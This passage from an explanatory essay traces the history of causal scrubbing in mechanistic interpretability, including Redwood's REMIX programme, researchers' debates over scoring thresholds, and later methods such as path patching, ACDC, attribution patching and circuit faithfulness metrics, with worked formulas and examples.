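The programming has since become easier. The documentation page *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* describes a toolkit that includes a causal scrubbing script, which runs on the IOI task with a single command. The script measures the KL divergence between the original and scrubbed outputs, so it also avoids the cancellation problem. The page calls causal scrubbing a strictly stronger test than activation patching but reports no scores.

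### REMIX

Redwood tried to teach the method to other people mainly through REMIX. It planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley for at least a month, mostly in December 2022 and January 2023, and to pay for their housing, travel and time. Applicants needed to know some Python and linear algebra but didn't need interpretability experience.

Participants were to spend the first week working through Redwood's own results. They would learn the library on Monday, replicate the basic findings about induction heads on Tuesday, investigate the same heads with causal scrubbing on Wednesday, repeat some of the parenthesis experiments on Thursday, and reproduce part of the IOI work on Friday. After that they would work in small groups on new behaviours, probably in GPT-2 small.

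Causal scrubbing led Redwood to think such a large group could do useful work. It had expected research by many people in parallel to be unreliable without a clear standard of evidence. It now planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research participants submitted for internal review. Participants could explore with any technique they liked, but they had to test their conclusions. Redwood acknowledged that the method could only reject explanations, not confirm them, but still expected it to make reviewing much more efficient.

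Shlegeris's comments on the programme were less confident than the rest of the announcement. He thought the research would probably be valuable enough to justify the programme, but he saw strong reasons to be sceptical and admitted that part of the motive was to train people and practise running large projects.

REMIX ran that winter. In spring 2023, critics of Redwood wrote that many of the projects had too little mentorship and failed in predictable ways. They based this on private conversations, so it's hard to judge how fair the criticism is. They also reported that much of Redwood's research never appeared in public, and that what did appear was often only on the Alignment Forum, a website that few machine learning researchers outside the AI safety community read or cite. Redwood published causal scrubbing there as a series of posts.

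REMIX probably gave a few dozen people some practice with causal scrubbing, which may be more people than have used it since. But they learned it on Redwood's own software, with Redwood's staff nearby, and within months Redwood had decided to work on something else.

### How high should the bar be?

Neel Nanda, who had helped explain the modular addition network, was one of the first to comment on causal scrubbing. He was excited about it and especially liked the idea that an explanation specifies which inputs are equivalent. He also called the exact algorithm "pretty involved and convoluted" and worried that it set too high a standard for what counts as a real circuit.

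That disagreement came up again a year later in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Nanda. By then Redwood had left the field, and Nanda was supervising a group of new interpretability researchers.

Nanda was optimistic because models could have been a complete mess inside, but researchers keep finding recognisable structure in them, such as induction heads. The Redwood side replied that induction heads don't exist, at least if the term means heads well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction. One of them first guessed that the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda thought this was absurdly low and asked what would happen if a program that does strict induction replaced the heads. The estimate then rose to 10–20%, supposedly in line with Redwood's causal scrubbing results. Redwood's published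 score for the standard account was 35%, so the sceptics were again remembering their results as worse than they were, unless they had a stricter version in mind.

They also disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation has to cover. Greenblatt argued for about 99% in large models, because most of what a language model learns is easy. Even GPT-2 small gets most of the way from a crude baseline to GPT-4. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7.0, an older model 2.1 and a newer model 2.0 (these numbers are only an illustration). An explanation that recovers 98% of the newer model's performance has a loss of

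$$7.0 - 0.98 \times (7.0 - 2.0) = 2.1,$$

which is no better than the older model. It might cover grammar and common facts while missing everything that makes the newer model more capable, and potentially more dangerous.

Nanda found this compelling, but he didn't accept the conclusion. He thought the difference that matters for safety probably comes from a few crucial places where the newer model is right and the older one is wrong, rather than from a slight improvement everywhere. Researchers could study those places. He also expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in strange ways, which would make 99% almost impossible to reach. He would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed 99% to be useful.

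His favourite example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of words that have already appeared in the text. His students' explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the full range of text, and a more specific version accounted for 30–40%. The other side didn't consider 30–40% a complete explanation, and asked why he had treated about 50% as a sign of success.

The most important disagreement about causal scrubbing was over what a low score means. Nanda suspected that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy ablations. Replacing an activation can change how the network rescales the residual stream, bring in strange information from another input, or separate two heads that normally cancel each other out. The reply was that he had given no reason to think clumsy ablations account for the loss better than an important error in the explanation does.

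Experiments could help answer this question. One of the Redwood participants suggested replacing the part of the network being explained with the explanation itself, then retraining the rest of the network or fitting a simple linear adjustment on top. If performance recovers, unfamiliar values probably caused the earlier drop. If it doesn't, the explanation probably leaves out information that the network needs. The retraining would have to be limited, because with enough of it the network could relearn the missing part by itself.

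The participants didn't resolve their disagreement or identify exactly what it was about. They did agree that a small set of important heads isn't yet an explanation, because someone still has to say what the heads do. This point favours causal scrubbing over simpler tests. In 2025, Nanda, then leading the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

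### Redwood leaves interpretability

According to Shlegeris, the negative results from causal scrubbing led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months after publication. He wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations, but was glad that causal scrubbing had helped convince it to stop.

The timing fits, because the critics who wrote about Redwood in spring 2023 understood that it was already moving away from circuits and didn't plan to continue the work beyond the next six months.

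But the scores can't have been the whole reason, because Redwood already had its main results when it advertised REMIX in autumn 2022 and was still optimistic. In the announcement, it listed the induction and parenthesis experiments under "improved proofs of concept", said the method had been straightforward to apply, and called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. A year later, Shlegeris cited the same induction experiments as bad news.

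Shlegeris also had doubts before the programme began. In the same announcement, he called the study of such easy behaviours "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that's where they can see. When Redwood took a preliminary look at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that this was more typical of language models.

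The low scores therefore seem to have strengthened a suspicion he already had. Later work, perhaps including Variengien's IOI test and the REMIX projects, may have done as much to convince him. Redwood also changed direction readily. It had already dropped a project on adversarial training, and the spring 2023 critics counted around ten people who had left, including two of causal scrubbing's eight authors.

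Whatever the cause, the people who knew the most about the method stopped developing it with several known problems still unsolved, including its exponential running time and the lack of a good way to handle continuous features.

### Which explanation fits best?

Most of this testimony comes from the people who invented causal scrubbing, and it is more flattering for them to think that the test was too rigorous for its field than that it was confusing or badly packaged. Some evidence comes from other researchers. OpenAI's researchers, who had no stake in the method, found it hard to satisfy, and Nanda said at the outset that the algorithm was convoluted. The ACDC paper is less independent evidence of how demanding the method is to run, because Garriga-Alonso worked on both that paper and causal scrubbing.

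Simple indifference is the weakest explanation for why few researchers used causal scrubbing. OpenAI's team validated its circuits carefully and wrote that safety guarantees from interpretability would require a way to do this. Other researchers also kept checking circuits, using easier tests. They seem to have wanted evidence that their explanations were faithful, but not enough to choose the most demanding test available.

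Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders too late for that to explain why causal scrubbing was slow to catch on. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally features that people can interpret. Barez and colleagues date its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024, several months after Shlegeris wrote that few people had followed up on causal scrubbing. The new method probably made a revival of causal scrubbing less likely. Barez and colleagues spend more than twenty pages on extracting features and only about one on causal verification. The features also vary continuously, which makes them a poor fit for causal scrubbing.

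It's harder to tell whether researchers avoided the test because of the effort or because of unflattering scores. Both reasons predict that people will use the method mainly on toy networks, which take the least effort to test and are the easiest to explain well. Poor scores on small networks would be the most informative evidence. If researchers often published them, effort would look like the main obstacle to testing larger networks. So far Redwood is the only group known to have published detailed scores of this kind. If effort was the problem, more people should start running the test now that the ready-made toolkit is available.

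Unclear scores probably further discouraged researchers from using causal scrubbing. A researcher who gets 60% has little reason to publish the result if even Shlegeris can't say whether that is good. The maze and tree studies avoided the problem because their results were close to perfect. Researchers could test this by running causal scrubbing on many networks with known mechanisms, publishing the scores that good and bad explanations typically get, and seeing whether more people then use the method.

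Low scores seem to be the main reason few researchers used causal scrubbing, mostly because easier tests gave better scores. OpenAI's choice of mean ablation is the clearest example, although its researchers also had technical arguments for it. But the few published cases aren't enough to confirm this, because they leave out anyone who ran the test, got a bad score and didn't publish it.

The REMIX participants could provide much better evidence. Redwood planned to make all of them run causal scrubbing on their serious work, with software and help at hand, so effort and indifference should have mattered much less for them than for anyone else. Their scores, and whether participants with low scores later published their explanations using a different test, would show how much bad results put people off causal scrubbing.

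## Path patching and automated circuit discovery: descent documented in the papers

REMIX influenced at least one project outside Redwood. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Arthur Conmy and colleagues present ACDC, a program that searches a network for circuits. They write that causal scrubbing inspired it and thank Redwood for supporting the work through REMIX. Few researchers ran the full causal scrubbing test, but some of its ideas may have reached others through easier tools.

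It is easy to exaggerate a debt like this. Papers offer four grades of evidence that one method influenced another:

- Stated inspiration: the researchers write that the earlier method led them to the new one.
- A formal special case: the new method is the old one with a restriction added. This proves a mathematical relation, but people can notice such a relation after the fact.
- Shared terms: both papers speak of resampling ablation, for example, though both may have picked it up from the wider field.
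- A bare citation: the earlier work appears in a list, and the rest of the paper would be the same without it.

A formal relation between two methods doesn't alone show which one influenced the other. Geiger (2025) fits causal scrubbing and path patching into the causal abstraction framework, but the framework also covers causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues published months before causal scrubbing.

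### Path patching came first

One version of path patching is a simplified form of causal scrubbing, but the earliest documented influence was that of the IOI work on causal scrubbing. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their IOI paper in November 2022 and didn't cite causal scrubbing. A month later, Redwood Research wrote that the IOI project had strongly inspired causal scrubbing.

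The dates don't fully establish which work influenced the other, because both teams worked at Redwood at the same time. Wang and colleagues thank Lawrence Chan and Ryan Greenblatt, who both worked on causal scrubbing, for their feedback. Redwood also didn't specify which part of the IOI work had inspired causal scrubbing.

Path patching deals with a weakness of ordinary activation patching. If a researcher replaces a head's output, every later part of the network that reads from it may change, so a drop in performance doesn't reveal which connection mattered. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of one sending head on a particular receiver, such as the queries of the name mover heads. They took an IOI sentence and a copy with three unrelated names, and ran the model four times:

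1. Run it on the three-name sentence and save the activations.
2. Run it on the IOI sentence and save the activations.
3. Run it on the IOI sentence again, but give the sending head its value from the three-name sentence and hold every other head at its value from the IOI sentence. Save the value that the receiver would compute.
4. Run it on the IOI sentence once more, put the saved value into the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

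Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route that passes through them. The MLP outputs can still change, so a route through an MLP counts as direct.

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. They first patched each head's direct route to the logits. Patching three of the heads sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, and they called these the name movers. Two others, which they called the negative name movers, had the opposite effect. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads. Finally, they patched the routes into those heads' values and found the duplicate token and induction heads.

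Causal scrubbing also starts at the output and works backwards, so this may be one of the things Redwood borrowed. But the original path patching tests one connection at a time and gives no score for a whole explanation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to evaluate their full circuit.

### One score for a set of paths

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to test any number of paths at once, in any computational graph. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill had earlier co-written the causal scrubbing post with seven others.

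In path patching, a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. Each run uses a reference input $x_r$ and a counterfactual input $x_c$. After treeification, which gives every path its own copy of the input, the important paths receive $x_r$ and all the others receive $x_c$. If the hypothesis $H$ is right, the output from these mixed inputs, $G_H(x_r, x_c)$, should equal the normal output $G(x_r)$.

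Two averages measure how far the output moves. Both use a function $\delta$ that measures the difference between two outputs, such as the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence between two probability distributions. The average unexplained effect is the change when only the unimportant paths receive the counterfactual:

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big]$$

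The average total effect is the change when every path receives it:

$$\text{ATE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big]$$

The score compares the two:

$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}(H)}\right) \times 100\%$$

We can work this out for the two-layer network used earlier to illustrate treeification:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

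Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = \max(0, z - 4)$, so the second layer outputs 0 unless its input exceeds 4. The reference input is 1 and the counterfactual is 2. The hypothesis is that every path matters except the one through $f_0$ and then $f_1$.

- On the reference input, the output is $f_1(2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 0 + 3 = 3$.
- On the counterfactual, it is $f_1(4 + 2) + 4 + 2 = 2 + 6 = 8$, so the total effect is 5.
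- With the counterfactual on the unimportant path only, it is $f_1(4 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 1 + 3 = 4$, so the unexplained effect is 1.

The hypothesis therefore explains $1 - 1/5 = 80\%$ of the effect. If we swap the two inputs, the output moves from 8 to 6, and the same hypothesis explains only 60%. Averaged over both pairs, the unexplained effect is 1.5 out of 5, so the hypothesis explains 70%.

The example also shows why it helps to work with paths instead of whole nodes. If a researcher could only call $f_0$ unimportant on every path, the output would rise from 3 to 6 and the score would be 40%, mostly because of a path the researcher did not mean to call unimportant.

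### How special a case?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call path patching a "simpler special case of causal scrubbing", in which the hypothesis does not specify which inputs are equivalent at a node. The hypothesis specifies where information travels, but not what any node does with it.

Redwood's toy example shows that path patching doesn't test what a node computes. Node A checks whether the first number exceeds 3. Suppose one researcher correctly identifies this, while another thinks A checks whether the first number is even. Both would mark the path from the first number through A as important, so their path patching scores would be identical. Causal scrubbing would distinguish the two hypotheses, because the second allows a 5 to be swapped for a 1, since both are odd, and that swap changes A's output.

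The restriction saves a lot of computation because each run needs only two inputs. Some explanations also lose nothing under it. For example, the causal scrubbing hypotheses about induction already left out what the nodes represent, so they were effectively claims about paths.

Path patching still differs from causal scrubbing in two ways, so it isn't a strict special case. It compares outputs input by input, whereas Redwood compared average losses. It also lets researchers choose the counterfactuals freely, including similar prompts, prompts with added noise, averages or zeros.

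The two methods also differ in that path patching uses the same counterfactual for every unimportant path, whereas causal scrubbing uses separate inputs for unimportant nodes that feed into different important ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defend the single counterfactual with the example of a network whose output is $x + f_0(x)$, where $f_0(x) = -x$. The two paths cancel, so the output is always 0. Changing $x$ from 3 to 7 on only one path moves the output by 4, but changing it on both leaves the output at 0. They argue that a researcher should be able to call such a pair of paths unimportant.

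Path patching has another documented ancestor in the work of Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that their intervention is exactly what Pearl had defined as a path-specific effect. The evidence that path patching descends from causal scrubbing is still good, since their paper acknowledges the relation and the two projects share an author. But path patching would make sense to someone who had read only Pearl and the IOI paper.

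### Induction, scored on a new scale

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the new method, path patching, to study induction in a two-layer attention-only transformer, the type of model Redwood had studied with causal scrubbing. They defined 0% on their scale as the result when every path through the two induction heads received an unrelated passage. They then revised the standard account of induction three times.

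| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Adds each token's own route through the first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 55.2% |
| Lets one head's key use the token it might copy | 73.5% |

The first two revisions resemble ones that Redwood made in its own study. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the routes separately, the first revision raised the score for the value from 64% to 86% and the score for the query from 49% to 73%. The score for the key rose only from 53% to 56%, which suggested that the key also uses information from before the previous token and led to the three-token window.

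To find out what was still missing, they looked at where patching raised or lowered the model's loss in individual passages, a method they call path patching attribution. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model did worse on words that had appeared before, such as "Newport", but better on "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival". The article had already mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival", so the intact model wrongly predicted "Folk". The patched model was worse at induction and so less prone to this mistake.

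Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that one of the two heads also does what they call parroting. It raises the scores of words that have already appeared, even when the word before them doesn't match the current word. This requires the head's key to carry information about the word that might be copied, but in the standard account the key carries information only about the word before it. Adding the missing routes brought the score to 73.5%.

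These percentages are on a different scale from Redwood's, so they can look worse than its scores, which rose from 35% for the standard account to 86% after revisions. Redwood compared average losses, in which increases and decreases can cancel, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute change on each token. Redwood also scored only passages ending in tokens after which induction tends to help, while the later study used ordinary text.

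The choice of text seems to explain much of the gap. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also report losses for the three-token hypothesis on Redwood's filtered passages, which work out to 76% explained, the same score as Redwood's own three-token hypothesis. The comparison is rough, since the corresponding losses on ordinary text give 44% rather than the 55% in the table, perhaps because they cover only one of the two induction heads.

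### Larger models and quick searches

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could also run path patching on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They studied prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 tends to complete with a somewhat larger number. Each counterfactual changed only the number in the sentence, so they could look for heads that use the number's value and ignore heads that only detect that it is a number.

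Two attention heads in GPT-2 small show how adding noise and substituting a different number can give different results. The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one head lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same to the other lowered it to 83.9%. Giving the heads a different number left it at about 88%. This fits the idea that the two heads help the model recognise a number but have little to do with which number it is. Researchers who used only noise would have counted both heads as part of the mechanism for choosing a larger number.

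They also tried building a hypothesis automatically. They ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by how much patching each one changed the output, then added heads to the hypothesis in that order. The first two heads recovered 72.8% of the effect and the first eight recovered 98.0%. They considered this a naive baseline and expected more advanced searches, such as ACDC, to do better.

### How ACDC finds a circuit

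When Redwood announced causal scrubbing, one intended use was automated search, in which a researcher defines a space of possible explanations and a program looks for the one that scores best. ACDC does this for a very simple kind of explanation.

A researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour and a corrupted version of each prompt that doesn't. For the Greater-Than task, one prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". GPT-2 small completes it with a number above 17, since a war can't end before it starts. The corrupted version doesn't rule out any ending.

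ACDC starts with the whole network and removes edges one at a time:

1. Take the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge that leads into the current node, temporarily replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the reduced network.
4. If the increase is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

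With $G$ for the original model, $H$ for the current reduced network and $H_{\text{new}}$ for the network without the edge, the rule is to remove the edge if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.05$ and the current divergence is 0.20. The algorithm removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.22, but keeps the next edge if removing it would raise the divergence from 0.22 to 0.30. The threshold limits the increase in divergence from each removal but not the total increase, so a hundred removals that each add 0.04 would bring the divergence to more than 4.

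A graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, too many to test every combination, so ACDC tests each edge once. The result can depend on the order in which it tests them, because whether an edge matters may depend on which edges ACDC has already removed.

### What ACDC recovered

In the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five component types in theirs. However, the manual circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC left out about three quarters of them.

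This run also used a task-specific score, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, in place of KL divergence. Over a range of thresholds, that score poorly separated the circuit's edges from the rest. It got 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance gives 0.5, compared with 0.85 for KL divergence, although Conmy and colleagues calculated these figures in a deliberately pessimistic way.

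On the IOI task, ACDC found a nine-head circuit in eight minutes, with all nine heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26. But it missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, but also added many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported. When ACDC was run to maximise the model's preference for the right name, no threshold recovered the negative name movers, because removing them improves that score. Leaving them out of a hypothesis can improve a causal scrubbing score in the same way.

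A third task shows that two circuits can agree well with each other without either being sufficient for the task. A small model completes Python documentation with the right variable name, and researchers had already worked out a 37-edge circuit for this. ACDC found a similar circuit with 34 edges. But when Conmy and colleagues replaced everything outside each circuit with corrupted values, both circuits favoured a wrong name over the right one on average. A larger circuit of 258 edges restored the behaviour.

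### Settings in which ACDC failed

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One reverses a list, and the other calculates the share of symbols so far that are "x". These are the only cases in the study where the correct circuit is known for certain. When ACDC replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, it scored 0.20 on the first and 0.68 on the second, on the same scale where 1 is perfect. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly.

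This result is some evidence against Redwood's view that values from other inputs make better replacements than zeros. It may not apply to trained networks, though, because a compiler can make zero the natural value for a part that isn't in use. In the Python task, replacing values with zeros gave a larger circuit that matched the model's predictions much less closely.

ACDC also can't find both inputs to an OR gate, a unit that is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on. Conmy and colleagues' example is

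$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x - y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. Suppose both are 1 on the normal prompt and ACDC replaces removed values with 0. When it removes $x$, the output stays at 1 because $y$ is still on, so the edge from $x$ goes. Removing $y$ as well would then change the output to 0, so that edge stays. The final circuit has one input, and the order of the search determines which one.

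Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this is a general problem with putting corrupted values into a normal run. When the inputs to an OR gate are corrupted one at a time, neither seems to matter. Putting normal values into a corrupted run reveals both inputs, but misses the inputs to an AND gate, which needs both to be on. Backup heads such as those in the IOI circuit behave somewhat like OR gates, so circuit searches in real language models may run into this problem.

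The failure also depends on the prompts. The network in causal scrubbing's toy example is also an OR gate, since it outputs "yes" if either of two numbers exceeds 3. The claim that only the first number matters recovered just a third of the performance, because the dataset included inputs on which only the second number exceeded 3. ACDC would keep both edges of its OR gate if the normal prompts included some with only $x$ on and some with only $y$ on. But researchers usually choose prompts that all produce the behaviour in the same way, which makes such cases rare.

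### What ACDC keeps from causal scrubbing

In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as built on causal scrubbing. For each edge, ACDC compares two causal scrubbing hypotheses, one that includes the edge and one that doesn't. It removes the edge if the hypothesis without it isn't much worse.

These hypotheses are much simpler than the ones Redwood tested because they specify only whether each path matters. ACDC treats every input as different for the nodes that matter and never swaps their values, so it can't test what those nodes represent. It takes the values of all the other nodes from a single corrupted prompt. Both choices make each test fast, and the total compute depends on the number of edges.

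ACDC therefore keeps the idea that an explanation implies which values a program can replace, but drops the swaps between inputs that share a claimed feature. Conmy and colleagues leave people to work out what the remaining parts do. They suggest that ACDC could do a first, coarse search before causal scrubbing tests a more detailed explanation, though few people seem to have used causal scrubbing afterwards.

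This is the clearest case of influence from causal scrubbing, because the papers state the inspiration and the methods are formally related. The projects also shared researchers. Conmy co-wrote the IOI paper, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both causal scrubbing and ACDC.

It is less clear whether causal scrubbing led Conmy and colleagues to replace activations with values from other inputs. They cite Redwood's argument for doing this, but they trace the practice to the interchange interventions of Geiger and others. They say they prefer it because more interpretability projects have used it.

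### Replacing experiments with estimates

Even one test per edge or node is too slow for large models. A 70-billion-parameter model can have 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and testing each one would require a separate run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, instead estimates all the effects from two forward runs of the model and one backward run that calculates gradients. For a node with value $n$, the estimate is

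$$\big(n(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - n(x_{\text{normal}})\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

where $L$ is the score for the behaviour. This multiplies the change in the node's value by how sensitive the score is to very small changes in it.

The estimate is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. The worked example for path patching shows both cases. With a starting input of 1, the second layer receives 3. Its output is flat there, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates that the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$ has no effect, when the real effect is 1. With a starting input of 2, the second layer receives 6, where its output rises linearly, and the estimated change of −2 is exactly right.

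Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in AtP* that estimates based on small changes can miss the effects of large ones in language models, especially for queries and keys. If a head gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change to its query makes hardly any difference, but a large change can move its attention elsewhere. They therefore recalculate the attention exactly and estimate only the effects on the rest of the model.

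They also found errors where a node affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the true total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. To reduce this problem, they repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient at one layer after another, which disrupts the cancellation.

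Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching only to shortlist nodes, then test the shortlist with ordinary activation patching to rule out nodes that look important but aren't. To check for important nodes that the method missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect a missed node could have. They tried this on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

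The faster method gives less certainty, because a low estimate doesn't prove that a node is unimportant. The claims are also narrower, since Kramár and colleagues wanted to find which parts matter and explicitly left aside what those parts represent.

They do credit causal scrubbing, but specifically for the choice to put corrupted values into normal runs, where they follow both Redwood and the IOI paper. They describe Redwood's argument for this choice and say that their own reason was closely related, since programs that search for circuits gradually corrupt more of the model. This is evidence of a shared design choice, but not of descent. The formula has older relatives in research on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Conmy and colleagues adapted a pruning score from 2019 to compare with ACDC, and the adapted score was the same as attribution patching except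 for an absolute value.

Kramár and colleagues write that Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy applied attribution patching to edges and used it together with ACDC. This avoids a separate run for every edge. Conmy and colleagues report that such estimates worked very well but were no better at finding both inputs to an OR gate.

### Learning the whole circuit at once

Another approach treats the search as a training problem. The researcher gives each part of the network a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. At 1 the part keeps its normal value, at 0 it takes its value on the corrupted prompt, and in between it takes a mixture of the two. Training adjusts all the masks together, keeping the model's predictions accurate while pushing as many of them as possible toward 0. The program then rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

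Subnetwork probing (2021) does this for parts such as heads and MLPs. Conmy and colleagues suggested that a version for edges might solve ACDC's speed problem, and edge pruning is such a version. Because it adjusts all the edges together, it doesn't need to test each one separately or remove them in a fixed order.

During training, however, the masks mix two activations, and the resulting mixture may never occur on any real input. Redwood objected to mean ablation for much the same reason. Rounding the masks at the end removes the mixtures from the final circuit, but they still influence which circuit the program finds.

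A flexible search can also find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by shuffling a trained network's weights so it could no longer do induction, then running each method on it. Subnetwork probing could still, to some extent, assemble parts of the broken network into something that imitated the original model, especially when it replaced values with zeros. The researchers concluded that ACDC was somewhat less likely to find circuits that don't exist.

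Learned masks come mostly from research on pruning and on what information networks contain, and subnetwork probing is older than causal scrubbing. The original version of subnetwork probing replaced parts of the network with zeros. Conmy and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts instead, so that they could compare the method fairly with ACDC. This change resembles causal scrubbing, but it could just as easily have come from activation patching, so it is weak evidence of causal scrubbing's influence.

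### Features, and the return of meaning

More recent searches often look for circuits made of sparse autoencoder features instead of heads or neurons. Speed matters even more in these searches because there are usually many more features than neurons, though only a few are active at a time. Kramár and colleagues mention successful autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features at each position for a layer of 500 neurons.

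Using features also reintroduces claims about meaning. A circuit that connects a feature labelled "plural noun" to one labelled "plural verb" explains more than one that connects two numbered heads. But someone usually chooses the label by reading examples on which the feature is active. The search tests only whether the feature affects the output, whereas causal scrubbing would directly test whether any two inputs that agree on the label are interchangeable.

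Heimersheim and Nanda's guide distinguishes exploratory patching, used to find the parts of a circuit, from confirmatory patching, used to check a finished explanation. They give causal scrubbing as a well-known example of confirmatory patching. Researchers used almost everything they took from causal scrubbing in exploratory tools, where a fast and slightly unreliable answer is often good enough.

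The guide also recommends a simpler way to confirm a circuit, by corrupting everything outside it on a wide range of prompts and checking that the behaviour survives. This keeps causal scrubbing's test of whether the parts outside the circuit matter but, like the mean ablation in the IOI paper, can't test what the parts inside do.

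## Experiments on faithfulness metrics: how far a circuit's score depends on the test

To confirm a circuit, researchers usually disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues did this for the IOI circuit in 2022, but thought this measurement alone wasn't enough. Later experiments showed that the result also depends heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the network.

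### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and let $F(M)$ be the same average for the full model. The faithfulness metric is the gap between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The full model's average is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, or 13%, which is where the circuit's score of 87% comes from.

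A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and its logit difference is 4 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ will measure a gap of zero between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's. GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

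They therefore added a completeness metric. The circuit and the model should behave alike not only when both are intact but also after a researcher removes the same set of parts $K$ from each. For every $K$ inside the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, removing $C_1$ from the circuit leaves nothing, so the logit difference is 0. Removing $C_1$ from the model leaves $C_2$, so the logit difference is still 4. The gap of 4 between the two results shows that the circuit is missing the other half, $C_2$.

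Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For each part $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which this change is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because of redundancy. If the circuit includes both $C_1$ and $C_2$, breaking one part of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ still works, but lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0 once $C_2$ is removed.

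A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets of whole heads, or about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they built up $K$ one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an interpretation for them. The circuit did better on minimality, though the threshold was low. Every part made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$.

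They also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and some of the heads that detect duplicates. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the worse explanation. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the search for the worst $K$ found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

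### What these metrics leave out

All three metrics are about which parts matter, so, unlike a causal scrubbing score, they don't depend on what the researcher thinks each part computes.

Wang and colleagues used separate experiments to test what the heads do, and these don't affect the circuit's 87% score. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

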